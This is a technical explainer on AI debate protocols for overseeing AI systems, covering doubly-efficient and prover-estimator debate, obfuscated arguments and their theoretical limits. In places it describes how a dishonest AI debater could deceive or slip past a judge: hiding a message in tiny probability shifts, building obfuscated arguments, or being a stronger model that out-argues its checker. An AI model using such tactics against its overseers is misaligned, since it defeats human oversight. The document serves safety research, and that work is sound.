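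The theorem itself is well supported, because a companion project, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, has a proof of the protocol's correctness that the software Lean can check. Its constants differ from the paper's, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues tell readers who are unsure to trust the formal ones. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the theorem "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step".

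The judge's tolerance also leaves Alice room to convey something the debate isn't about. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a debater who wants to do this as well as win. For example, Alice has to show that a bridge is unsafe, and she also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance is to blame. She can shift every probability slightly up or down according to the hidden message. As long as the shift Δ is below 1/(16d), an honest Bob will rarely object and the verdict stays about as reliable as before. The information about the message in the record still grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the record reveals the message.

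With K = 1, the largest shift in this range is 1/2,400, and Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps, so the result matters mainly for very long records. The result also concerns what a reader could extract in principle, which may be far more than a human judge would notice. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object to Alice's average deviation over the last W steps, which exposes shifts of 1/(d√W) or more. This exposes shifts in the range that was safe for Alice only if W exceeds 256, and the judge must then audit the whole window instead of one step.

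### Claims that come with a witness

People can often write a procedure for checking a proposed answer even when nobody can write one for finding the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend both protocols to this case. Alice first writes a witness, which is a solution and the argument supporting it, and the debaters then dispute whether M, the checking procedure, accepts it. In the caffeine example, the researcher could simply ask whether caffeine improves learning. Alice's witness would be a plan for finding out and a justification of every part of the plan. M would consist of two instructions, to check that each part of the justification is clearly correct and then to carry out the plan.

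These are the claims in NPᴼ and MAᴼ. The bounds are the same as before, except that T is now the time it takes to check the witness. If the claim is false, every witness fails, so Bob only has to run the check on the one Alice wrote. If the claim is true, Alice needs a valid witness, and the theorems assume that she already has one. The time to find it doesn't count towards her budget, and an honest Alice who can't find one loses a debate about a true claim.

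### What the full record costs

In a recursive debate about RSA-2048, the dishonest debater could claim in a single line that the number has no prime factor below X. In doubly-efficient debate, each step must be a claim that a person could judge directly, so the debater would have to write out a division for each candidate factor, and there are far too many. If a false argument is short enough to write out, the honest debater can go through it in about the same time and find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano had argued that debates between efficient debaters can establish only conclusions in MA. Doubly-efficient debate stays within that limit and reduces the human work of reaching those conclusions.

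In return, Alice has to write the entire human-checkable argument, although the judge will read almost none of it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of an AI model that submits a large change to a code base. The model would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. In a recursive debate, it would have to supply that detail only for the part the reviewer disputes.

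Of the four budgets, the protocol does best on the honest debater's computation relative to the dishonest one's, since the honest debater wins whatever resources the opponent has. It also does very well on the judge's time, provided that single steps are short. Checking whether two clauses conflict is a short step, but checking whether anything in the contract conflicts with anything else would make l as long as the contract. The protocol needs one human judgement if people are consistent, and possibly millions if they aren't. The honest debater's own computation is within budget only if T is small enough for a model to write out every step. This condition excludes the most cases, because it rules out every argument that is too long to write, however easy its steps are.

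The theorems also assume that the honest debater has perfect access to human judgement. Even rare mispredictions add up over a long record, and a better-informed Bob needs only one to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be too strong for AI models. They leave open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough, and what happens when people themselves answer some questions wrongly. The protocol reproduces the verdict that M would reach with real people, including the effect of any errors they would make.

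Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two models of equal ability, one of them truthful. The theorems require an honest debater who can carry out M, but the two debaters need not be equally able. They also show that whoever argues for the right answer can expect the higher reward. This incentive favours honesty but doesn't guarantee that training will find the honest strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also keep the debate running after training, without human raters. A user relies on Alice's output as long as Bob raises no objection, so Bob has to remain competent and willing to object.

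### A second oracle for machine intuition

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up to the paper, deals with arguments that are too long to write. It first considers the objection that some AI reasoning may have no form that humans can check. Human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, and according to the extended Church-Turing thesis, a standard machine can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. A version that humans can check should therefore exist and be at most polynomially longer. But a polynomial such as n¹⁰⁰ can still make it too long to write in practice. For example, a model may have learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data, while the argument humans would need to check the rule is about as long as the data.

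The follow-up represents this gap with two oracles, H for human judgement and D for the debaters' own heuristics. Each answers a question with yes, no or "I don't know". D can answer every question that H can, and some that H can't. By assumption, a longer procedure using only H can reproduce every answer from D, and a function specifies how much longer it is.

Suppose that an argument has 1,000 steps, that each of them consults D, and that each of D's answers expands into 1,000 steps that people could judge. The full record has a million steps. A recursive protocol seems to avoid writing most of them:

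1. Alice writes the 1,000 steps that rely on D.
2. Bob names one that he says is wrong.
3. Alice expands that step into 1,000 human-checkable ones.
4. Bob names one of these, and the judge checks it.

Alice has written 2,000 steps instead of a million. The difference grows quickly with more levels of heuristics, each relying on the one below. With four levels of 1,000 steps each, she would write 4,000 steps instead of 10¹².

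The protocol fails because D can also answer "I don't know". Suppose it gives that reply to all 1,000 questions. Alice still gives a definite answer to each, and exactly one is wrong. Bob can tell that she is claiming knowledge she doesn't have, but he doesn't know which answer is false. If he guesses, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. To be sure, he has to expand all 1,000 steps, which brings the total back to a million. The intervals in the RSA example have this structure, and a dishonest Alice can produce them with very little work. This couldn't happen in the original protocol, because the debaters could predict the human answer at every step.

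### Testing whether Alice knows

Alice's real lie is that she can answer such questions at all, and the follow-up explores a way for Bob to expose it. He multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice the same kind of question about where the product's factors lie. Bob knows the answer, so Alice loses the debate if she replies falsely. The method requires questions with a trapdoor, a hidden solution that Bob plants when he writes them, and Alice must be unable to tell these questions from the real ones.

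Bob can't always plant a solution. Nobody knows how to work backwards from the output of a cryptographic hash function to its input. If the task is to find a w that, hashed together with a given x, produces a fixed output, Bob can't make up solved examples any more easily than Alice can solve them. The task has a trapdoor only if the required output is part of the question, because Bob can then choose x and w himself, compute their hash, and set the result as the target.

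Assuming that each kind of question comes up about as often as its opposite would guarantee trapdoors, but it would also require the debaters to solve problems that they can't. Under this assumption, Bob could pick a problem and a candidate solution at random and, if the candidate failed, pose the opposite problem, which it solves. However, the opposite of an easy problem can be intractable. For example, finding a short route between two towns is easy, while finding a route longer than a given length that visits no town twice is NP-hard.

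A reader objected that the fresh copy of Alice could answer "I don't know". The reply was that she could, that this would count against her only if Bob's questions were provably about as hard as the disputed ones, and that nobody had found a useful way to state such a condition.

Another commenter suspected that obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct outside special cases such as factoring, because they must spread a small chance of error over many steps. According to the reply, weaker forms are common. When the task is to find the best option, Alice often knows that more work would turn up a better option than the one she named. Bob can usually win those debates with more computing time, and a judge can test the answer by checking whether it changes when one side gets more resources. Factoring is different because a long search may reveal nothing until it finds a factor. By then the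 team had found another protocol with better properties but had not yet published it.

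## Prover-estimator debate

Recursive debate can handle arguments that are too long to write out, which doubly-efficient debate can't, but it is open to obfuscation because Bob has to choose which subclaim to pursue. Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion but gives that choice to Alice. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice must then pick a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

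Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published the protocol in June 2025. Their main theorem contained an error, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun later found and fixed. The corrected theorem appears in the July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which lists all six as authors.

### Rules and payoffs

Everyone knows in advance the rule by which the subclaims settle a claim, for example that the claim holds if most of its subclaims do. Alice first says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. Each round then has five steps:

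1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. This yields a probability for each subclaim and also lets him say that some are likely to fail together.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and the rule turns it into a verdict on the current claim. Alice gains if the verdict departs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it departs in the other.
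5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

After d rounds, a person judges the remaining claim directly. If that claim concerns part of a longer proof, a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate must supply that part, so Alice can't adapt the proof to how the debate has gone.

The rounds count down from d to 1, and the human check is round 0. Alice's payoff in round k is rᵏ × s × (v − p), where p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and v is 1 if the verdict is "true" and 0 if it is "false". The sign s is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Since r is below 1, later rounds count for more. Alice also first gains rᵈ⁺¹ if a random draw with Bob's opening probability agrees with her opening answer. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

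Suppose Alice claims that a new billing function works and offers six pieces of evidence. The function counts as working if at least four hold up, and all six do. The debate has one round before the human check, and r is 1/2. If Bob is honest, he gives the function a 100 per cent chance of working, and Alice receives only the first reward, 0.25.

Suppose Bob says 40 per cent. The first payment falls to 0.10 on average, and Alice says 40 per cent is too low. Bob can answer truthfully again and give every piece of evidence 100 per cent. The draw then always favours the function, and Alice earns 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.30.

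He can instead stay consistent by saying there is a 60 per cent chance that some three of the six pieces fail together. His estimate for each piece is then 70 per cent, and the draw favours the function 40 per cent of the time, as he first said. Alice earns nothing on average in that round. But she then picks any of the six, says that 70 per cent is too low, and earns 0.30 when a person confirms it.

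| Bob's behaviour | First payment | Round 1 | Human check | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Opens with 40%, then tells the truth | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Opens with 40%, then stays consistent | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Lying leaves Bob 0.15 worse off either way. But he can gain by lying if the function works only when all six subclaims hold. He can then open with 40 per cent and say there is a 60 per cent chance that exactly one of the six fails. These estimates are consistent and put each subclaim at 90 per cent, so the human check earns Alice only 0.10. Her total is 0.20, and Bob does better than he would by being honest. Setting r to 1/6 would make this lie leave Bob worse off again, but it would also cut the first payment from 0.25 to 0.03.

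### A flaw that nobody can find

Suppose that Alice makes 1,000 subclaims in the RSA-2048 debate, one for each interval that she says contains no factor. In an ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have to name the one false subclaim.

In the new protocol, Bob gives the claim that the number is prime a probability of zero, since he has run a primality test. He then says that exactly one of the 1,000 subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This is consistent with his first answer and gives each subclaim a 99.9 per cent probability of being true.

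Alice now has to pick an interval and say how Bob is wrong about it. If she says "too low", she is right 999 times in 1,000 and gains 0.001 each time, on the scale of the human check. Once in 1,000 she is wrong and loses 0.999. Her average gain is zero, as it is if she says "too high". She doesn't get the first reward either, because Bob's opening probability never agrees with her claim. If she splits her chosen interval into another 1,000 parts, Bob's error on a typical part falls to about one in a million.

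Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the everyday example of a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant Python function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even its author may not know where they are. A reviewer who has to point to a bug may fail, but can still express a general suspicion if asked only how likely each part is to work. Alice can benefit from these estimates only if she knows more about the parts than the reviewer does.

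Alice would gain if she secretly knew the factor of RSA-2048, because she could pick the right interval, say 99.9 per cent was too high, and earn 0.999 in a debate in which her main claim was false. When a commenter asked about such cases, Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with the same heuristics, such as two copies of one model. He thinks Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar Bob who can read her reasoning or her context. If Alice is a much stronger or very different model, he expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

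### Constructing the estimator

A bookmaker can set odds that no customer can beat without knowing which horse will win. Bob is in the same position, but he has to set odds against whatever strategy Alice uses, and most strategies are more complicated than cutting a range of numbers into equal parts.

Alice must be unable to distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth. A test can run Alice a few times and do a little further computation. It receives the subclaims, Bob's probabilities and a set of answers, and returns a score between −1 and 1. Bob succeeds if, for every such test, the average score changes by less than some small δ when the true answers replace answers drawn from his probabilities. Theorists call this property "outcome indistinguishability". Alice's payoffs are themselves scores of this kind, so if Bob succeeds, she earns less than 2δ on average in any round after the first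 payment.

The proof that such a Bob exists builds him by repeated correction:

1. Give all 2^q combinations of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test that tells these probabilities from the truth with an advantage of at least δ.
3. Shift the probabilities slightly to reduce that advantage.
4. Repeat until no test succeeds.

Suppose Bob gives every subclaim a probability of 50 per cent, but Alice can recognise a group of subclaims of which 80 per cent are true. A test based on her ability to recognise this group exposes the difference, and the correction raises Bob's probabilities for the group. This procedure is a form of online gradient descent. A known bound on the method's errors guarantees that 2^(2q)/δ² corrections are enough, up to a constant factor.

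Bob's final strategy is to apply the list of corrections in order, consulting Alice for each one. The list's length depends on the number of subclaims and on δ, but not on how hard the subclaims are to settle. Bob can therefore keep up with Alice even on questions neither can answer.

Nobody can run the procedure, however, because it compares Bob's probabilities with the true answers at every correction, and working those out may take exponential time. The proof shows that a short list exists without giving a practical way to find it. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, says the exponential time is probably unavoidable and asks for natural assumptions that would allow a polynomial-time version. A developer would have to hope that training finds a good Bob from the rewards alone.

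### Stability and its correction

The billing example shows that the payoffs must take account of how strongly errors about subclaims can affect the main claim. The measure of this is stability. A decomposition is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim can change the probability of the main claim by at most ρε. This must hold however Bob combines the errors. (The smallest such ρ equals the fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of how many queries a computation needs.)

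When at least four of six true subclaims must hold, ρ is 2, because Bob has to make three of them fail to overturn the claim. When all six must hold, ρ is 6. The corrected protocol sets r to 1/ρ, which is why r = 1/2 worked in the first case and failed in the second.

The June 2025 preprint instead measured errors in conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim given the answers to the subclaims before it, and considered only estimates in which every conditional probability was within ε of the truth. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, the overall probability of each subclaim.

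The two definitions give very different results when subclaims fail together. Suppose the main claim holds if at least four of its six subclaims hold, and let ε be 10 percentage points. If each subclaim has at most a 10 per cent chance of failing, whatever happened to the earlier ones, the main claim has at most a 1.6 per cent chance of failing. But suppose Bob gives a 20 per cent probability that some three of the six fail together. Each subclaim still has only a 10 per cent chance of failing overall, but the main claim now has a 20 per cent chance of failing.

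The old definition ignored this second set of estimates. Once the first subclaim fails, each of the others fails with 40 per cent probability, which is outside the permitted 10 points. But Alice would see that conditional error only when the first subclaim failed, which happens in one draw in ten.

The correction also affects how errors change from one level to the next. The old theorem required ρ to be 1/2, so that an error in the subclaims would be halved in the main claim. Under the new definition, ρ is at least 1 whenever wrong sub-answers could overturn the claim, because Bob can always say that all the subclaims fail together with probability ε. At best, errors stay the same size, and they usually grow.

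### What the theorem guarantees

Completeness requires that Alice know the right answer to the original question and to every subclaim that can come up, and that her decomposition be ρ-stable at every level. If each condition holds on all but a fraction γ of questions, an honest Alice has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on all but a fraction 2γ of them. This holds whatever Bob does and however much he computes.

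Alice achieves this by always choosing the subclaim whose probability is furthest from the truth. If Bob opened with a false probability, he is penalized either in the round where he returns to the truth or in the human check. Because r equals 1/ρ, the higher value of each later round exactly offsets the amount by which an error can shrink from one round to the next.

Soundness holds without either condition. For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob of limited size who keeps her average payoff below a/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where a is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. An Alice who answers 70 per cent of questions correctly therefore earns on average at most 70 per cent of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus the margin.

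A developer could in principle use this bound to judge whether training has worked. If Alice's average payoff is close to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ and Bob is as good as the theorem requires, she must be answering nearly all questions correctly. But her payoff can also be high because Bob is badly trained, and the developer can't distinguish the two cases by the payoff alone.

The requirement that Alice know the answer to every subclaim keeps stability from being trivial. Irving mentioned in the discussion of the protocol that one could otherwise extend a problem to arithmetic over a larger set of numbers, as single-prover proofs do. Any claim would then always have plenty of independent evidence, but Alice might have no way to compute it. The requirement also excludes many ordinary questions. AISI notes that the theorems guarantee nothing about the output when no perfect answer exists. AISI asks for a formal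 definition of honesty, weaker than correctness, under which a debate would at least return a model's best guess.

### Sound arguments that lose

Since only completeness depends on stability, a developer who wrongly assumes that arguments are stable loses useful answers but doesn't reward false ones. Bob can defeat an unstable argument by slightly lowering the probabilities of many subclaims. This works even when the argument is correct, because the protocol doesn't distinguish correct unstable arguments from incorrect ones. Alice may have several arguments for a true claim, and she needs only one to be stable. Unstable arguments lose on average, so training should push her towards the stable one.

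*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* argues that this restriction is natural where people make fuzzy judgements, since a conclusion that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise subclaims deserves suspicion anyway. Scientists who pool many studies test for such dependence by leaving out one study at a time and seeing whether the conclusion still holds. In code review, the restriction means that Alice has to provide enough tests to show that the code probably works, even though Bob has doubts about each test.

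The defence is less convincing for a mathematical proof or a long derivation, where every step has to hold. Beth Barnes, commenting on the original definition, understood it to exclude every argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs. The corrected definition admits such arguments, but the guarantee for an honest Alice can become very small. With six subclaims at each of ten levels, she is guaranteed 1/2¹¹, or 1 in 2,048, if four of every six must hold. If all six must hold, the guarantee is 1/6¹¹, about 1 in 363 million. The human check in a single debate can be worth almost 1 to either side, so a difference that small would be very hard to detect in training.

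Many arguments that are mostly robust also have a weak point. AISI gives the example of a debater who first explains what a question means and then presents several pieces of evidence. If the explanation is wrong, more evidence cannot correct the answer. The 2025 theorems treated such steps as known to everyone, including Bob, which AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. AISI suspects that accidental mistakes at these steps do less damage than deliberate ones, and that a protocol that only had to prevent deliberate mistakes could require less stability.

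### Evidence that fails together

Under the new definition, extra evidence makes an argument stable only if the main claim itself follows from most of the evidence, as it did for the billing function. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a theorem that enough independent evidence for each human judgement always yields a stable version of an argument, but they had proved it for the old definition. Their method takes a majority vote over the evidence, an idea that goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Under the new definition, this method can raise ρ. Suppose a claim needs all ten of its subclaims, so ρ is 10. If Alice backs each subclaim with 21 pieces of evidence and takes the majority, Bob can say that 11 of the 21 fail together, and ρ for the whole argument rises to about 19.

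Even then, somebody has to know that the rule is right. Suppose each of 11 tests gives the correct verdict on the function 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. If all 11 compare the function with the same faulty reference, they are all wrong together, and the majority is wrong 1 time in 10. Every subclaim that a test passed may then be true while the function is broken, and Bob can't win by lowering the probabilities of these subclaims, because a person will confirm them.

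Independence therefore affects safety in a way that stability does not. The 2025 preprint acknowledged that asking people more questions about the evidence can't establish that it is independent without further knowledge, such as what caused what. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim could even tell whether they are independent.

AISI considers this a general danger when AI systems supply the evidence for their own claims, because many pieces of evidence that look independent may come from one source and make people overconfident. The judges are another shared source of error, since people's biases are similar and persist over time. One of AISI's open problems is whether a debate could settle the question of independence, perhaps with a protocol designed for that purpose.

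### Averages, equilibrium and computation

The soundness bound applies to Alice's average payoff over a distribution of questions, so it doesn't guarantee that Bob wins the debate about any particular false claim. If Alice is wrong about 5 per cent of 10,000 contracts, the theorem gives no way to find those 500, which could include the most important ones. Bob's corrections are also fitted to the questions in that distribution, so the guarantee doesn't extend to other kinds of questions. The 2025 preprint expressed the belief that an average-case analysis was necessary, but Li and colleagues have since designed a protocol with worst-case guarantees for the same class of problems.

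The second limit is that Alice must commit to her strategy before Bob chooses his. The theorem gives a Bob for each Alice, but a different Alice may require a different Bob. Bob's strategy is constructed by playing Alice against herself, so hers must be fixed first. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader, here Alice, commits to a strategy and a follower then responds as well as possible. If the conditions for completeness fail rarely enough, Alice answers less than a fraction 5ε of the questions incorrectly in every approximate equilibrium of this kind, where ε is a small error level that determines how accurate Bob must be.

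In doubly-efficient debate, Bob had a single strategy that worked against every opponent. Li and colleagues consider this kind of equilibrium much more stable and easier to reach in training. To approximate the Stackelberg equilibrium, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns from debates against an opponent who has adapted to her.

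The third limit is Bob's computing budget. The bound on his size grows as q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question. With six subclaims per claim (q = 6), ten levels (d = 10), ρ = 2 and ε = 0.01, the margin η has to be about 1 in 200,000. The bound exceeds 6 × 10¹⁸ even without the factor n and the theorem's omitted constant, whereas writing out the whole argument would take only 6¹⁰ basic claims, about 60 million.

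For questions of a given length, each further level multiplies the full argument by six and the bound on Bob's work by little more than four, so the bound eventually becomes the smaller of the two. At ten levels, the theorem doesn't show that the protocol saves any work, but it gives only an upper limit, and a trained Bob might need far less. AISI asks whether researchers can remove any of the factors in the bound and whether some protocol could reach honest equilibria with less computation for the players.

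Of the four budgets, the protocol does well on human judgements, since a person decides one basic claim per debate. Alice can also stay within her own budget, because she expands only one path through the argument. The protocol does less well on the honest side's computation relative to the dishonest side's when Bob is honest. He then needs a multiple of Alice's computation, and although that multiple doesn't depend on how hard her subclaims are, it can be enormous.

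### What the result changes about obfuscation

Barnes, who had described the obfuscation problem with Christiano in 2020, commented in 2025 on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving replied that he agreed.

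Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving about debate, asked Barnes to explain. He wrote that even if she had always known that obfuscation threatens only completeness, the result should still be significant news to most other people who know about the problem. He also asked whether she worried that the small Bob in the proof might have no practical use. Barnes answered that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post, and that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem. The difficulty, she said, was telling honest arguments of a certain kind from obfuscated ones. She had never denied that a judge could be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

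Prover-estimator debate improves on a judge of that kind because an honest Alice can now win with a long argument if the argument is stable. This helps with claims that have many separate lines of support. It changes little for the long physics derivations that led Barnes and Christiano to the problem, because one wrong step in those could undo the conclusion.

How much the protocol helps then depends on how often true claims have stable arguments that are short enough to use. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in the physics experiments may plausibly have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent evidence. She also thinks counterexamples are easy to find, though perhaps rare, such as Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without seeing any translated examples. She sees a tradeoff between stability and compactness, and thinks what matters is how quickly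 a judge exploring the argument gains evidence about which debater is dishonest.

She describes another possible solution, a protocol that detects when the debaters understand an argument well enough to find any flawed part quickly. For example, mathematical concepts let debaters quickly check a proposed step in the proof that a primality test works. Such a protocol could accept some arguments that are both long and unstable.

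Pfau proposed a way to measure how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters see a textbook's proof of theorem X, and a judge who can't see it must decide whether the proof uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater may present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater has to argue from what would be natural or clear in a textbook. Pfau regards this as a stand-in for research advice in general, and is unsure what independent evidence would look like there.

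## Sensitive arguments and the cost of finding a flaw

Prover-estimator debate needs a Bob that nobody knows how to construct in practice. In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Bob can then either show that a few wrong answers would be enough to overturn her conclusion, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim at random and continue the debate about that. He doesn't have to know which subclaim is false or estimate any probabilities.

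Their example is an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. Such a project is hard to review directly because it contains many small decisions and nobody writes down all the requirements. For example, it might go unstated that the agent shouldn't calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and report the most surprising one. Suppose the agent's results depend on a modelling assumption, and everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Each subclaim is then that a particular paper is correct and supports the assumption.

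Alice says two thirds of the papers do. If the assumption is unjustified, at most half of them do, so she must have wrongly affirmed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one at random from the two thirds she affirmed. His chance of picking one she wrongly affirmed is at least 1/6 divided by 2/3, which is 1/4. If he makes eleven independent picks, his chance of finding at least one is at least about 96 per cent, however many papers there are.

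Now suppose Alice says 50 of 99 papers support the assumption. A single wrong answer can reverse the majority, so checking one of the 50 at random may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. The protocol lets him object instead that the claim is too sensitive.

### The rules

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the rule for combining subclaims (here a majority vote), the number of levels d, and a limit on how sensitive an argument may be. Alice answers the original question, and each level then has three steps:

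1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers each of them. Under the agreed rule, these answers must lead to what she said about the current claim, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result is above the limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. This becomes the current claim.

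After d levels, a person answers the remaining question, and Alice wins if her answer was the same.

The agreed rule must also reject any breakdown whose subclaims don't settle the claim. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify that the rule does this, which is plausible for a vote among published papers but less so for the forty questions about a contract, where the flaw was in an interaction that none of the questions covered. The rule may reject correct breakdowns that are hard to verify. This prevents Alice from establishing some true claims, but it doesn't let false ones through.

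### Fractional block sensitivity

The calculation in step 2 starts from Alice's list of answers. A block is a set of subclaims, and it is sensitive if changing all its answers would change the verdict. When Alice affirms 50 of 99 papers, each affirmed paper is a sensitive block by itself. When she affirms 66, a sensitive block must include at least 17 of the affirmed papers.

Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, measures how many sensitive blocks fit into the list without using any subclaim more than once. Blocks may count fractionally. Each sensitive block B gets a weight w_B of at least zero, and ρ is the solution of a linear program:

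- maximise the sum of all the weights w_B
- subject to the condition that, for every subclaim, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1.

Suppose a claim needs two of three subclaims and Alice affirms all three. Any two of them form a sensitive block. If weights must be whole numbers, only one pair can have weight 1, because any two pairs share a subclaim. If fractions are allowed, each of the three pairs can have weight 1/2. Every subclaim is in two pairs, so its total weight is exactly 1, and ρ is 3/2. If a claim needs all q of its subclaims, each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself and can have weight 1, so ρ is q.

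This form of the program lets Bob show that an argument is too sensitive. Suppose the limit is 4 and Alice affirms 50 of 99 papers. Bob can name five of the 50 and point out that she would lose her majority if any one of them were wrong. Those five blocks make ρ at least 5, which is above the limit. He doesn't have to claim that any of the papers is wrong.

To choose where to look, Bob uses the dual, a companion problem that every linear program has. The bakery's certificate in the discussion of evaluation and generation was a solution to a dual. Here the dual puts weights on subclaims instead of blocks:

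- minimise the sum of the weights tᵢ, none of them below zero
- subject to the condition that the weights inside every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first problem as packing blocks and the dual as hitting every block with as little total weight as possible. The two problems have the same optimal value, so the weights tᵢ add up to ρ. Bob divides each weight by ρ and uses the results as his probabilities.

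These probabilities work because Alice's wrong answers form a sensitive block whenever her conclusion is false. Correcting all of them gives the true answers, which lead to a different verdict. Every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, so Bob picks a subclaim she answered wrongly with probability at least 1/ρ. With 66 of 99 papers affirmed, each affirmed paper has weight 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. This is slightly below 4 because a false majority requires 17 wrong answers, a little more than a sixth of 99.

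The weights can be unequal, which helps with arguments that have one weak point, such as the explanation of the question in AISI's example. Suppose that the conclusion needs the explanation and at least five of nine pieces of evidence, and that Alice affirms all ten subclaims. The explanation gets weight 1 and each piece of evidence 1/5, so ρ is 2.8. Bob picks the explanation with a probability of 36 per cent and each piece of evidence with about 7 per cent. His chance of finding an error is at least 36 per cent whether the explanation is wrong or five pieces of evidence are. If he chose evenly among the ten, he would find a wrong explanation only 10 per cent of the time. (The robustness condition that Chen and colleagues use for single-prover proofs corresponds to the special case of equal weights.)

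Each additional step that the conclusion requires adds 1 to ρ. With this evidence, an argument with one such step is within a limit of 4, but an argument with three has a ρ of 4.8, which exceeds the limit.

Aaronson's *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World*, which predates AI debate, studies a verifier who receives a claimed list of bits and can look up the real ones. The verifier must accept if the claimed list is correct, and must reject at least half the time if the real bits would give a different result. Bob's task is the same, with Alice's answers as the claimed list. The number of bits the verifier has to look up is within a constant factor of ρ. The same number measures stability in prover-estimator debate.

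### The chance of reaching a flaw

Suppose that Alice's answer to the original question is wrong and that ρ is within the limit at every level. Bob's first pick is a subclaim that she answered wrongly with probability at least 1/ρ. If it is, she now has to defend another false answer, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. After d levels, the probability that a person faces a question she answered wrongly is at least

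1/ρ × 1/ρ × … × 1/ρ = ρ⁻ᵈ.

If she breaks a rule along the way, she loses sooner. The proof assumes nothing about her strategy or her computing power.

With three levels, 99 subclaims for each claim and ρ set to 4, the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 basic claims, but a single debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. That is too low to rely on, so the judge holds several debates and rejects the answer if Alice loses any of them. All k debates miss the flaw with probability at most (63/64)ᵏ, which falls below 5 per cent at k = 191. If each final question takes a person five seconds, 191 debates take 16 minutes of human time, while judging every basic claim would take about 1,350 hours.

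An honest Alice answers 99 subclaims at each level, or 297 per debate and about 57,000 over 191 debates. That is far fewer than she would need to write out the full argument.

The saving depends on the margin by which Alice's evidence supports her. The table assumes that she affirms the same number of papers, or of other subclaims, at each of the three levels:

| Affirmed out of 99 | Fewest wrong answers if the claim is false | ρ | Debates for a 95% chance of catching her |
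|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | about 374,000 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | about 2,300 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 485 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 174 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 22 |

In the first row, the debates are worse than reading every basic claim. The affirmed answers rest on 50³ = 125,000 basic claims, so reading them all takes a third as many judgements as the debates and is certain to find the flaw. In the other rows, a modest increase in the margin makes a large difference. The developer chooses the limit on ρ, and a higher limit admits more arguments but requires more debates for each.

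A low ρ at each level isn't enough if there are many levels. The standard way to break up a computation is to halve it repeatedly, as in the original debate theorem. Both halves must be correct, so ρ is only 2. But an argument of 50,000 steps takes 16 halvings, so the chance of reaching a single flaw may be as low as 1 in 65,536. Whenever every subclaim has to hold, ρ equals q, and ρᵈ is the number of basic claims. The protocol therefore saves nothing on a long proof in which every step is necessary.

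When ρ is below q, the saving grows with the size of the argument. With 99 subclaims and ρ = 4, the number of debates is roughly proportional to the size of the full argument raised to the power 0.3. Li and colleagues call this a polynomial speedup because, in their standard setting, d grows with the logarithm of the question's length.

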